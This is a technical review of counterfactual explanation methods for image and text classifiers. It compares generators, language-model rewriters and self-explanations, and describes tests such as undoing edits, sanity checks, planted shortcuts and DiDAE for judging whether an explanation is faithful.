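The reply is right that the smudge flips the network's decision, which anybody can confirm by running the network on it. The reply is less convincing if it treats every stroke of the smudge as something the network uses. Some strokes may come from the part of the logits that affects no decision. Others may come from the search, since Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo sometimes overshoots when they don't restrain the energy term.

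Their 2026 proposal, counterfactual training, is based on the view that smudges are unhelpful and that the classifier is at fault for them. The method generates counterfactuals during training and uses those that reach the target class as negative examples. The loss lowers the energy of real images of that class and raises the energy of these counterfactuals. Half-finished counterfactuals, which have changed only slightly, serve as adversarial examples that the network must still label correctly.

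The 90% reduction in implausibility mentioned earlier comes from a synthetic dataset of points arranged in circles. Across nine datasets, the average reduction was 16% on one measure and 25% on another. On MNIST, the only image dataset, the first measure improved by 6% and the second was too noisy to support a conclusion. Some counterfactuals also became harder to find. On census income data, the share of successful searches fell from 99% to 68%.

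Networks trained with only the energy part of this loss resisted adversarial attacks better, so their decisions must have changed. In principle, though, a network could satisfy that part by adjusting only the free part of its logits, which would make its counterfactuals look better without changing any of its decisions, including those based on shortcuts. Even when decisions do change, plausible counterfactuals don't guarantee that a shortcut has gone. If the smiling people in the training photographs wear make-up, a counterfactual that adds both a smile and make-up will match the real examples very well.

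Counterfactual training also lets the developer protect a feature such as age, which usually makes the network less sensitive to that feature. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that other features can act as proxies for the protected one.

All of this requires the training data and permission to change the classifier, both of which a developer has and an outside auditor lacks. The developer can even apply the method late in training. An auditor also needs to explain the network that made the original decisions, and explaining a retrained one wouldn't do that.

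### Compared with an outside generator

| Method | What it needs besides the classifier | Images it has explained |
|---|---|---|
| ECCCo without the conformal term | Perhaps a few examples for tuning | Small digits and clothes |
| DISC | An error predictor trained with the classifier | Faces and skin lesions, 96 × 96 pixels |
| Kelly and colleagues | Images that the classifier labels as the target class | Brain scans and skin lesions |
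| Counterfactual training | The training data and control of training | Small digits |
| LDCE-txt | Stable Diffusion and a name for the class | Faces, flowers, pets and ImageNet objects, 256 × 256 pixels |

ECCCo uses no generator, so if it adds glasses to a counterfactual for smiling, they can't have come from the web-scale photographs that Stable Diffusion learned from. It also doesn't need a class name that a text-to-image model understands.

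Replacing the generator with the classifier mainly reduces image quality. An auditor who has the weights of an ordinary classifier but no training data can realistically choose between LDCE-txt, ECCCo without its conformal term, and DISC without its error predictor. Only LDCE-txt has produced readable changes to large photographs under those conditions.

The auditor could still run a pixel search like ECCCo alongside LDCE-txt, which would probably miss a shortcut such as the copyright tag. ECCCo can change any pixel. If the classifier relied on the tag, ECCCo might leave an ugly smear in the bottom right corner, and the auditor would then know where to look.

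## Does the same hold when a language model explains a text classifier?

Largely, although the faults are easier to find in text. Here the explainer is a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, which rewrites a text so that a separate classifier changes its label. Such a model learned from web-scale text, so it is an outside generator in the same loose sense as Stable Diffusion. (Its training data probably include many of the public film reviews and news articles that researchers use as tests.)

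Take an invented classifier that adds up word scores and labels a restaurant review "positive" if the total is above zero. "Lovely" scores 1, "charming" 0.5, "rude" −0.5 and "but" −2, because "but" mostly introduced complaints in the training reviews. All other words score 0. A language model reverses only the remark about service, and someone then undoes its edits one at a time:

| Version | Text | Score | Label |
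|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lovely soup, but the waiter was rude. | −1.5 | Negative |
| Rewrite | Lovely soup, and the waiter was charming. | 1.5 | Positive |
| "But" restored | Lovely soup, but the waiter was charming. | −0.5 | Negative |
| "Rude" restored | Lovely soup, and the waiter was rude. | 0.5 | Positive |

The last two rows show that the label depended on "but", which the language model changed only to make the sentence read well. A reader who saw only the first two rows would conclude that it depended on the waiter. If each of ten separate edits can be kept or undone, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the text, and a small classifier can score them all quickly.

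### A reference that people wrote

Text also offers a reference for what the explanation should have been, which image studies rarely have. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) in each rewrite. For example, a worker might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one without changing what the review said about the food. The originals and rewrites together came to 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled every aspect of each text and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the intended aspect now had the intended value.

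These edits need not change the classifier's label, so many of them aren't counterfactuals in the strict sense. They measure how much a concept matters to the classifier:

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

Suppose a classifier predicts 2.1 stars for a review and 3.6 for the human edit with better service. Service was then worth 1.5 stars to it. If an explainer estimates 1.8, its error is 0.3. (The benchmark compares the probabilities for all five ratings rather than a single number.)

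The people who wrote the edits knew nothing about any classifier, so the same pairs can test explanations of any of them. The pairs can also show directly how a classifier responds to a change in the text. Changing service from bad to good raised human ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the predictions of BERT, a standard language network trained on the original reviews, by 1.42. For food, the two figures were almost the same (1.84 and 1.90).

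Image researchers have no equally broad collection, probably because changing only one feature in an image of a face is much harder than rewriting a sentence. Human edits are imperfect too. Many of the workers rewrote most of a review to change one aspect, so the classifier may be responding partly to the new wording.

When Abraham and colleagues tested established explainers on CEBaB, a very simple baseline did as well as or better than all of them. The baseline looked up another real review with the desired aspects and used the classifier's output on that review.

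### Rewriting or matching?

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) compares that approach, called matching, with having a language model rewrite the text. The prompt specifies which concept to change and which others to hold fixed. The language model rewrites the text without using the classifier, so every classifier gets the same rewrites, as in He and Gori's image method. But here the explanation is the change in the classifier's output when one named concept changes, and that differs between classifiers.

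Gat and colleagues propose a minimum standard for faithfulness, which they call order-faithfulness. If S is the explainer's score for a concept change and E is the change's true average effect on the classifier, then for any two changes:

S(change 1) > S(change 2) if and only if E(change 1) > E(change 2)

An explainer may get the sizes of effects wrong as long as it ranks them correctly. Explainers based on approximate counterfactuals provably always meet this standard, provided that the approximations produce the right output on average. A language model could easily break that condition. If it makes the whole review more enthusiastic whenever it makes the waiter friendlier, the explainer will overstate the effect of service every time.

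On CEBaB, rewriting won clearly. The errors below are averages over five classifiers and three ways of measuring distance.

| Source of the comparison text | Error |
|---|---|
| Small language model trained on CEBaB's human edits | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 |
| Random review with the desired value of the concept | 0.66 |

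ChatGPT's error was only 0.04 higher than the small model's, even though the small model had learned from edits in the benchmark and ChatGPT used none of them. Averaging over ten rewrites instead of one reduced ChatGPT's error from 0.32 to 0.29.

More recent evidence points the other way. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that explainers can score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, which language models do well when texts are short and simple. Their own benchmark uses explicit equations instead of human editors. In its set of job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, turns each set of values into a personal statement, using a template and a made-up persona. To make the reference counterfactual, they change one value, recompute everything that depends on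 it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same template and persona.

| Method | Error: all five classifiers | Error: DeBERTa | Error: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Matching with a general text encoder | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on the dataset | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Rewriting also put pairs of effects in the right order only 49% of the time for individual texts, about as often as guessing would. (The theorem concerns averages, so this doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that the theorem's condition is hard to meet.)

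The best matcher's lead may overstate the benefit of using the classifier's own data, which here means picking texts from the same artificial world. The lead is largest, at 0.34, for DeBERTa, a classifier trained to predict the same label from the same kind of text as the matcher's encoder, so the encoder may be close to a copy of the classifier. For GPT-4o, which had no training on the dataset, the lead is 0.10. Gat and colleagues had tried a similar encoder on CEBaB, and it did no better than picking a random review.

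The two benchmarks also measure different things. When LIBERTy changes an applicant's gender, the reference text may also change the applicant's education, because the equations link them. The rewriting prompt allowed such changes, but the language model had no access to the equations. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier responds to gender itself would prefer an edit that leaves education alone, but LIBERTy would count that edit as an error. Its results are therefore good evidence that a rewriter can't infer how concepts depend on one another in unfamiliar data, but weaker evidence that edits to a single concept misrepresent the classifier.

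### More flips, bigger changes

Other explainers prompt the language model for a strict counterfactual, one that flips the label. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, did this without giving the language model any examples or extra training. They explained DistilBERT, a small classifier, on film reviews, news topics and pairs of sentences where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other. In one version, they prompted the language model directly for a minimal change. In the other, the language model first lists the words that caused the label and then may change only those. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with edit size as a share of the text's length.

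| Task | Direct: flip rate | Direct: edit size | Words listed first: flip rate | Words listed first: edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.6% | 56% | 93.6% | 39% |
| News topics | 90.1% | 55% | 62.5% | 19% |
| Sentence pairs | 79.4% | 16% | 66.6% | 9% |

These models are now old, but the trade-off is still useful to know. Asking the language model directly for a counterfactual flips the label of nearly every film review by rewriting more than half of the text, and with that many changes, undoing the edits teaches us little. Having the model list the important words first keeps the changes smaller but doesn't make the explanation more faithful. The model is given only the text and its label, so it has to infer which words mattered to DistilBERT from the words that usually matter for that label.

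Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran an adversarial attack that swaps single words. It flipped the classifier's label on 79.6% of the film reviews while changing about 4% of the text. So text classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial changes too, but a person can see which words were swapped.

Newer explainers make more use of the classifier. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model proposes a rewrite and the classifier labels it. If the label isn't the intended one, the model gets feedback and tries again. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, as the rewriter and BERT as the classifier, the flip rate for news was 42% with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' direct prompt and 89% with iFlip when the feedback was the classifier's confidence. However, the similarity between original and rewrite, measured by a sentence encoder, fell from 0.71 to 0.47. For film reviews, the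 flip rate rose from 92% to nearly 100% and the similarity didn't fall.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the language model which words most influenced the classifier, which is the information a faithful explainer would seem to need. On news, this gave flip rates of 85% to 86%. Having the language model criticise its own failed attempt gave 90%, although that criticism includes no information about how the classifier works. The classifier may therefore contribute mainly by rejecting failed attempts, while the language model's next attempt still depends on what it has learned about news topics.

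Rejected rewrites can also be informative. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which examined counterfactuals in several languages, found that language models often just insert a word like "not" or add a sentence that contradicts the rest of the text. If a classifier still labels "the waiter was not rude" as negative, it may be ignoring "not". An explainer that reports only successful flips would omit this evidence.

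Even a correct edit can have side effects. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that someone can change a patient's gender in a prompt by stating it outright or by replacing the pronouns, and a model may respond differently to the two wordings. Part of the apparent effect of gender could then come from the phrasing. Trying several wordings of the same change would help separate the two effects.

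### When the classifier explains itself

If shared training data made an explainer faithful, a language model should explain its own decisions very well, because the generator and classifier are the same network. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Each model judged short descriptions of people or houses, for instance whether a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors would cost more than $1.5 million. It then had to change the description so that its decision would change. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, so Mayne and colleagues had the model judge all of them, which let them find the nearest one that flipped the decision.

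When the prompt only asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always produced a valid one, but on house prices it overshot the nearest flip by 42% of the largest possible distance. Asked to make a house expensive, it often set every feature to its maximum, which doesn't show where the model's decision changes. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, about 40% of o3's answers were valid, and those overshot by 1% to 2%. Across all seven models, this change of prompt lowered the average flip rate on the income task from 97% to 36%.

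In a separate test, o3 picked the nearest of four houses every time, so the models' failures didn't come from an inability to measure distance. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, and found that it treated the decision as an external model's and never tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for ordinary text. Across the ten open models tested, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On film reviews, it went from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, whose edits also stayed close to the original. But nobody knows the smallest edit that would flip a film review's label, so this test can't detect overshooting,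 unlike Mayne and colleagues' test.

Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate "faithfulness", though it measures validity. They also checked what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked as reasons for the label. Having the model list its key words first usually raised that share and kept the edits smaller, but it didn't consistently raise the flip rate.

Both papers tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their results may understate what current models can do. But they show that an explainer with the same training data as the classifier, and even the same weights, isn't guaranteed to produce a good counterfactual. In Mayne and colleagues' tasks, the nearest inputs that flipped the model's prediction were found by running the model on other inputs, and an outside explainer with access to the model could have found them the same way.

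### What carries over to images

Undoing edits one by one only partly carries over. A text comparison tool can list every changed word, and the rest of the text stays exactly the same. An image generator, however, may slightly alter a whole face, and a smile has no clear boundary. Even in text, undoing only some of the edits can produce an odd sentence. Few people would write "Lovely soup, but the waiter was charming", and a more complicated classifier might react to the oddness.

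A generator trained on ordinary portraits omits the copyright tag because it can't draw it. A language model can write or delete any line, but it may omit an edit that is irrelevant to its instructions. Suppose a classifier has learned to mark down reviews that end with "Sent from my phone". A language model asked to make such a review positive would praise the food and leave that line in place, because the line has nothing to do with being positive. If the label flips, the counterfactual doesn't reveal the shortcut. An auditor who suspects the line can have it deleted and run the classifier again, but an auditor with no suspicion still depends on which edits the language model makes.

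## How can such an explanation be checked?

Some tests of a counterfactual require only a way to submit pictures to the target classifier, while others require its weights, its training data or the ability to retrain it. Many tests can expose additions, like the needless glasses in the toy example, but fewer can expose omissions, like the make-up missing from the same picture.

### Undoing changes and pasting features in

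The easiest test is to undo each visible change and resubmit the picture, which works best if the classifier returns a score. In the toy example, the classifier's logit is 2s + c − 2, and a counterfactual might add a full smile, some make-up (c = 0.5) and glasses.

| Version | Logit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All the changes | 0.5 | Smile |
| Glasses removed | 0.5 | Smile |
| Make-up removed | 0 | Smile |
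| Smile removed | −1.5 | No smile |

The logits show that the glasses have no effect and the make-up has a small one, but the labels alone make both look irrelevant. Checking the labels for all eight combinations of the changes wouldn't reveal this difference, because the label is "smile" whenever the full smile is present.

In a real photograph, the check requires cutting out a region and blending in the original, and the classifier may respond to the seam. A sensible control is to cut and blend a region the explainer did not change and measure how much the score changes.

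Undoing an explainer's changes can't reveal a feature it left out, such as make-up it never added. But someone who suspects an omission can add the feature to pictures and see whether the classifier's output changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure reliance on a hospital tag this way in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take pictures without the tag that the classifier doesn't assign to a given class, add the tag, and count how many switch to that class. If more than 85% switch, they say the classifier relies on the tag. This test needs no generator, but a tag is much easier to add to a picture than an enlarged heart.

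To find an omission that nobody suspects, an auditor could copy patches, one at a time, from a face labelled "smile" into the same place in a face labelled "no smile". If a patch from the bottom right corner raises the "smile" score and no counterfactual changed that corner, the explainer has probably missed something. An 8 × 8 grid takes 64 queries per pair of faces. This test would miss a shortcut spread thinly over the whole picture, such as one hospital's staining colour.

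*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies a related test to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and can explain their answers in words. The method edits the evidence cited in the model's explanation and then repeats the question, without access to the model's internals. An auditor could treat a counterfactual picture the same way, by writing down what it seems to show, such as "the classifier uses lipstick", and then changing only the lipstick with an ordinary photo editor.

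### Other seeds and other generators

Farid and colleagues ran LDCE five times on each of several photographs and found that the random starting noise influences which features appear or disappear. If a hair clip changes in only one of the five runs, it probably doesn't matter much to the classifier. But a change that appears in every run may still be something the generator added, because a generator that associates smiles with lipstick will do so whatever the noise.

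A second generator, trained on different data, can expose some of these associations. It can also expose an omission if it can draw something the first one couldn't. An auditor learns more from disagreement between the generators than from agreement, since two collections of portraits can easily share a link between make-up and smiling.

A higher faithfulness score is not enough reason to choose one generator over another. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains classifiers of time series, accepts three interchangeable generators, from a simple statistical model to a diffusion model, and warns that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while making the measurement less meaningful. It therefore tests the generator directly, by checking how often real observations fall within the ranges the generator predicts. The default generator's predictions were off by 0.23 to 0.40, where 0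 is perfect, on the same kinds of data where its explanations scored as most faithful.

### Keeping the generator and changing the classifier

If an explainer draws the same smile whichever classifier it is explaining, we can't learn much about any of them from the smile. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones, working from the output layer down, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Heatmaps made from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, a popular method. Guided Backprop, also popular, gave almost the same heatmaps however much of the network they randomised. Its heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any classifier.

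They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise its training pictures. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit in each picture, although these classifiers had learned nothing general about digits. Looking at the maps was a poor way to catch such failures. One method's map still showed a bird's outline after they randomised several blocks of layers, even though its positive and negative values no longer matched the original map's at all.

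The result of such a test depends on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. A counterfactual explainer should also be tested on photographs with several features it could change. An auditor could replace the smile classifier with one that detects glasses but keep the prompt "a photo of a smiling person". If the explainer still changes the mouth, the change probably comes from the generator.

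LDCE needs this test more than most explainers. Suppose an untrained classifier's gradient is unrelated to the generator's direction for a smile. About 16% of the patches would still pass LDCE's filter by chance, and in those patches the average cosine between the two directions would be about 0.75. Over the whole latent code, the cosine would rise from roughly zero before filtering to about 0.3 after it, if all patches are equally strong. LDCE also rescales what is left, so it could produce part of a smile even though the classifier is untrained. Farid and colleagues ran DVCE without its target classifier, but they don't report a similar run for LDCE.

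An auditor can run the same kind of test on explainers that don't use gradients, by shuffling the scores before GCD trains its copy of the classifier or shuffling the predicted labels before TIME learns its class tokens.

Another useful check is to add noise to a photograph and let the generator denoise it without the classifier's guidance. Any visible change in this plain redraw comes from the generator. If the target classifier's score for the redraw differs greatly from its score for the original, the generator has probably disturbed something that the classifier uses. This can reveal an unsuspected omission, such as a copyright tag that the noise may have wiped out and the generator couldn't restore. On X-rays, the share of decisions that flip in plain redraws would also show how much of the explainer's flip rate is unrelated to the classifier's guidance.

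### Looking for new photographs

A counterfactual suggests a claim about the classifier, and new photographs can test that claim without a generator. Farid and colleagues did this for a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. They took photographs it had misclassified and used LDCE-txt to change them until the network gave the correct label. The results suggested that it misclassified young bald eagles because they lack an adult's white head and tail. It also mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas and confused closed-toe sandals with running shoes.

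They first tried to make more examples with InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures according to written instructions, but it often failed to follow them. So they searched the internet for 50 photographs of each kind. They then fine-tuned the network's last layer on the ImageNet training set plus 25 of the 50 photographs, and tested it on the other 25.

| Subject | Misclassified, out of 50 | Reduction in error rate on the 25 test photographs |
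|---|---|---|
| Young bald eagles | 88% | 40% |
| Painted wooden spoons | 74% | 32% |
| Closed-toe sandals | 48% | 16% |

The reductions are almost certainly percentage points, because 40%, 32% and 16% of 25 photographs are exactly 10, 8 and 4.

This is some of the best evidence that an explainer built on outside data can reveal something true about a classifier. The counterfactuals led Farid and colleagues to look for young bald eagles, and the network misclassifies most of them.

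It is weaker evidence of why the network makes the error. Young eagles also have mottled feathers and darker beaks, and any of these could be the cause. Farid and colleagues don't report error rates for adult eagles, plain spoons or open-toed sandals, which would show how much worse the network does on the suspected groups. Photographs of the same sandal with its toe open and covered would be better still, since little else would differ. Changing a feature that the classifier ignores should make no difference, so this comparison can expose a feature that the explainer wrongly added, though not one that nobody thought to photograph.

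The improvement from fine-tuning is weak evidence for the explanation. Training on 25 examples of almost any difficult group should help with that group, whatever the reason for the errors. The gain for sandals was also only four photographs. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all four would be improvements one time in sixteen.

### Planting a shortcut

Anyone who controls the training can plant a shortcut and so know part of the right answer in advance, as Rodríguez and colleagues did with their smiling men. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues also varied the shortcut's strength by training three classifiers for each task, on data where 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive examples contained the shortcut. They used a diffusion model to add the shortcut to test pictures that lacked it and remove it from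 those that had it. The table shows how much the classifier's confidence changed on average, whether up or down.

| What the classifier predicts | Planted shortcut | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Age | Smile | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

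The test puts the classifiers in the right order every time. But the edits changed the heart classifier's confidence by 0.12 even at 50%, where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. An auditor who had only the 75% classifier and saw a change of 0.15 couldn't tell whether that classifier relied on pacemakers or was reacting to side effects of the editing.

The direction of the change in confidence helps distinguish a real shortcut from side effects of the edit. Side effects seem to push confidence up about as often as down, so they mostly cancel out on average, while removing a real shortcut pushes it down. When the diffusion model removed a pacemaker, the three classifiers' confidence changed by an average of +0.01, −0.14 and −0.40. Adding the object is worth testing as well as removing it. For the 75% lung classifier, removing a drain lowered confidence by only 0.01, but adding one raised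 it by 0.10.

All of this assumes that the auditor already suspects the pacemaker. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. They planted tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds as shortcuts, then explained the classifiers with heatmaps, scores for named concepts, and lists of influential training pictures. None of these methods reliably revealed the shortcut. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the classifier didn't use it.

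They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For classifiers that relied on a planted shortcut, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, only those who saw the concept scores rejected these classifiers, with a median of 2. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares the explanations of classifiers with and without a shortcut and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

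Neither result is conclusive for counterfactuals. Unlike a heatmap, which can only highlight what is already in a photograph, a counterfactual can add a tag to a photograph that has none. It has this advantage only if its generator has learned to draw tags.

Bender and colleagues also use planted shortcuts to ask whether counterfactuals help anyone repair the classifier. In their 2025 experiments, a simulated user who knows the right answers reviews the counterfactuals and corrects the training data, and the classifier then trains again. The score is the share of its errors that this removes, on test pictures without the planted correlation:

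gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

For the smile classifier with the copyright tag, DiME flipped far more decisions than ACE but had a gain of only 3.0%, compared with 37.8% for ACE. Bender and colleagues' explainer flipped 94.0% of decisions and had a gain of 69.6%. Gain is sensitive to omissions, because a user who never sees the tag change can't correct for it. An outside generator that can't draw the tag should therefore have a gain close to zero, even if it draws smiles well.

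### Trying the counterfactual on a retrained copy

The non-adversarial rate, as Bender and colleagues call it, is the share of flips that also work on the retrained copy of the classifier described earlier. A low rate suggests that the flips depend on accidents of one set of weights. A high rate is harder to interpret, because the rate leaves out pictures whose decision never flipped. In a test on synthetic squares, ACE scored 100% but had flipped only 3.4% of the decisions. The 2026 paper therefore also reports the share of all pictures for which the flip works on both classifiers.

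The test isn't designed to find additions or omissions. A smile can still change the copy's output when the picture also adds needless glasses, and that output doesn't show whether the picture leaves out other features.

Training the copy requires data, ideally the pictures the original was trained on. An auditor without them could train the copy on other photographs, using the original's scores for them. But if those photographs contain no copyright tags, the copy can't learn how the original responds to tags. A counterfactual that correctly revealed the original's reliance on the tag might then fail to change the copy's score and look adversarial.

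Using the original training pictures causes the opposite problem. If smiling and make-up always occur together in them, the copy could use only make-up even when the target classifier uses only smiling. A counterfactual that raises both features flips both classifiers and so passes the test, though each classifier uses only one of the features. We can infer from the shared flip that smiling and make-up go together in the data, but not which of them the target classifier uses.

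Bender and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a meaningless pattern could pass the test in much the same way. They give more weight to gain because such a pattern shouldn't help anyone repair a classifier.

### Searching a dictionary of features

The explainer in that paper, DiDAE, combines several of these checks. It starts with a frozen image encoder, such as CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers z. A dictionary supplies directions in the space of these lists, many of which stand for something recognisable, such as graffiti. To change feature k, DiDAE moves z along the direction v_k:

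z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) · v_k

Here c_k measures how strongly the picture has the feature. The new value c′_k is the highest or lowest found in a set of real pictures, which discourages edits far beyond anything real. A diffusion decoder then generates the picture from z′.

To find out which features a classifier uses, DiDAE first fits a linear copy of it that relies on as few dictionary directions as possible. Those directions become the candidates. DiDAE discards any edit that wouldn't flip the linear copy's decision, generates pictures of the rest, and runs the real classifier on them. A flip counts as verified only if the real classifier changes its decision and the encoder shows that the feature changed as intended in the new picture. DiDAE then ranks the directions by their verified flips.

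Bender and colleagues tested this on a planted shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using only fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The water-jet direction ranked first, with 444 flips of the linear copy, 109 flips of the real classifier and 92 verified flips. A direction labelled "hertfordshire" had 309 flips of the linear copy but only 4 verified flips, which shows why checking against the real classifier is important. The test was a little easy because they had used the same dictionary direction to select the training pictures, which guaranteed that the dictionary contained the shortcut.

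The rail-tracks shortcut came from ordinary ImageNet pictures of freight cars and passenger cars and was not planted. Among 6,144 directions, tracks ranked second, with 40 verified flips. Graffiti, which earlier researchers had reported as a shortcut for freight cars, ranked third. The paper's first author marked the tracks as spurious after looking at before-and-after pictures. Fine-tuning on edited pictures that kept their original labels then raised group accuracy slightly, from 96.4% to 97.2%, as reported earlier.

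The decoder and the classifier had both trained on ImageNet, so this was not a test of an outside generator. Only part of the explainer was independent, because the dictionary came from CLIP and the classifier used a different network.

DiDAE can expose omissions that nobody suspected, as long as the dictionary contains the feature and the decoder can draw it. It is worse at ruling out additions, because the encoder confirms that the intended feature changed but not that everything else stayed the same. Bender and colleagues say that the tracks edits often rearranged the whole scene, which would make it hard to undo the changes one by one.

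### Who can run which test?

| Test | Developer | Outside auditor | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo changes or paste features in | Yes | Yes | Only if they can resubmit pictures |
| Other seeds and generators | Yes | Yes, but some explainers need the weights | No |
| Randomise, swap or remove the classifier | Yes | Yes, but some explainers need the weights | No |
| New photographs | Yes | Yes | Perhaps with photographs of themselves |
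| Plant a shortcut | Yes | Only in a classifier of their own | No |
| Non-adversarial rate | Yes | With substitute training pictures | No |
| DiDAE's ranking | Yes | With the classifier's scores and a suitable decoder | No |
| Repair the classifier | Yes | No | No |

Outsiders find it hardest to tell whether the explainer would have shown a particular shortcut. A developer can find out by training one version of the classifier with the shortcut and one without, then seeing whether the counterfactuals differ. The developer also has the pictures on which a hidden shortcut is most likely to appear.

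An outside auditor can run a similar experiment on a substitute classifier. They could train a small one on public photos of faces, with copyright tags added to the smiling ones, and explain it with the generator they plan to use on the real target. If the tag never appears in the counterfactuals, the explainer can miss this kind of shortcut. Even if the tag does appear, the explainer could still miss it in the real target, which may use the tag less. For the target itself, undoing changes, redrawing pictures without guidance and collecting new photographs are all easy enough to do routinely.

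A person affected by a decision usually gets one counterfactual and no access to the classifier. They may notice that their skin is lighter in the picture or that it shows them with glasses, but they can't find out on their own whether that change affected the score. They could ask whoever runs the system to undo that one change and report the new score, which takes a single query. If the system accepts a second application, they could also submit another real photograph of themselves, for example to compare the results with and without their glasses. That would tell them something about the classifier without relying on a generator.
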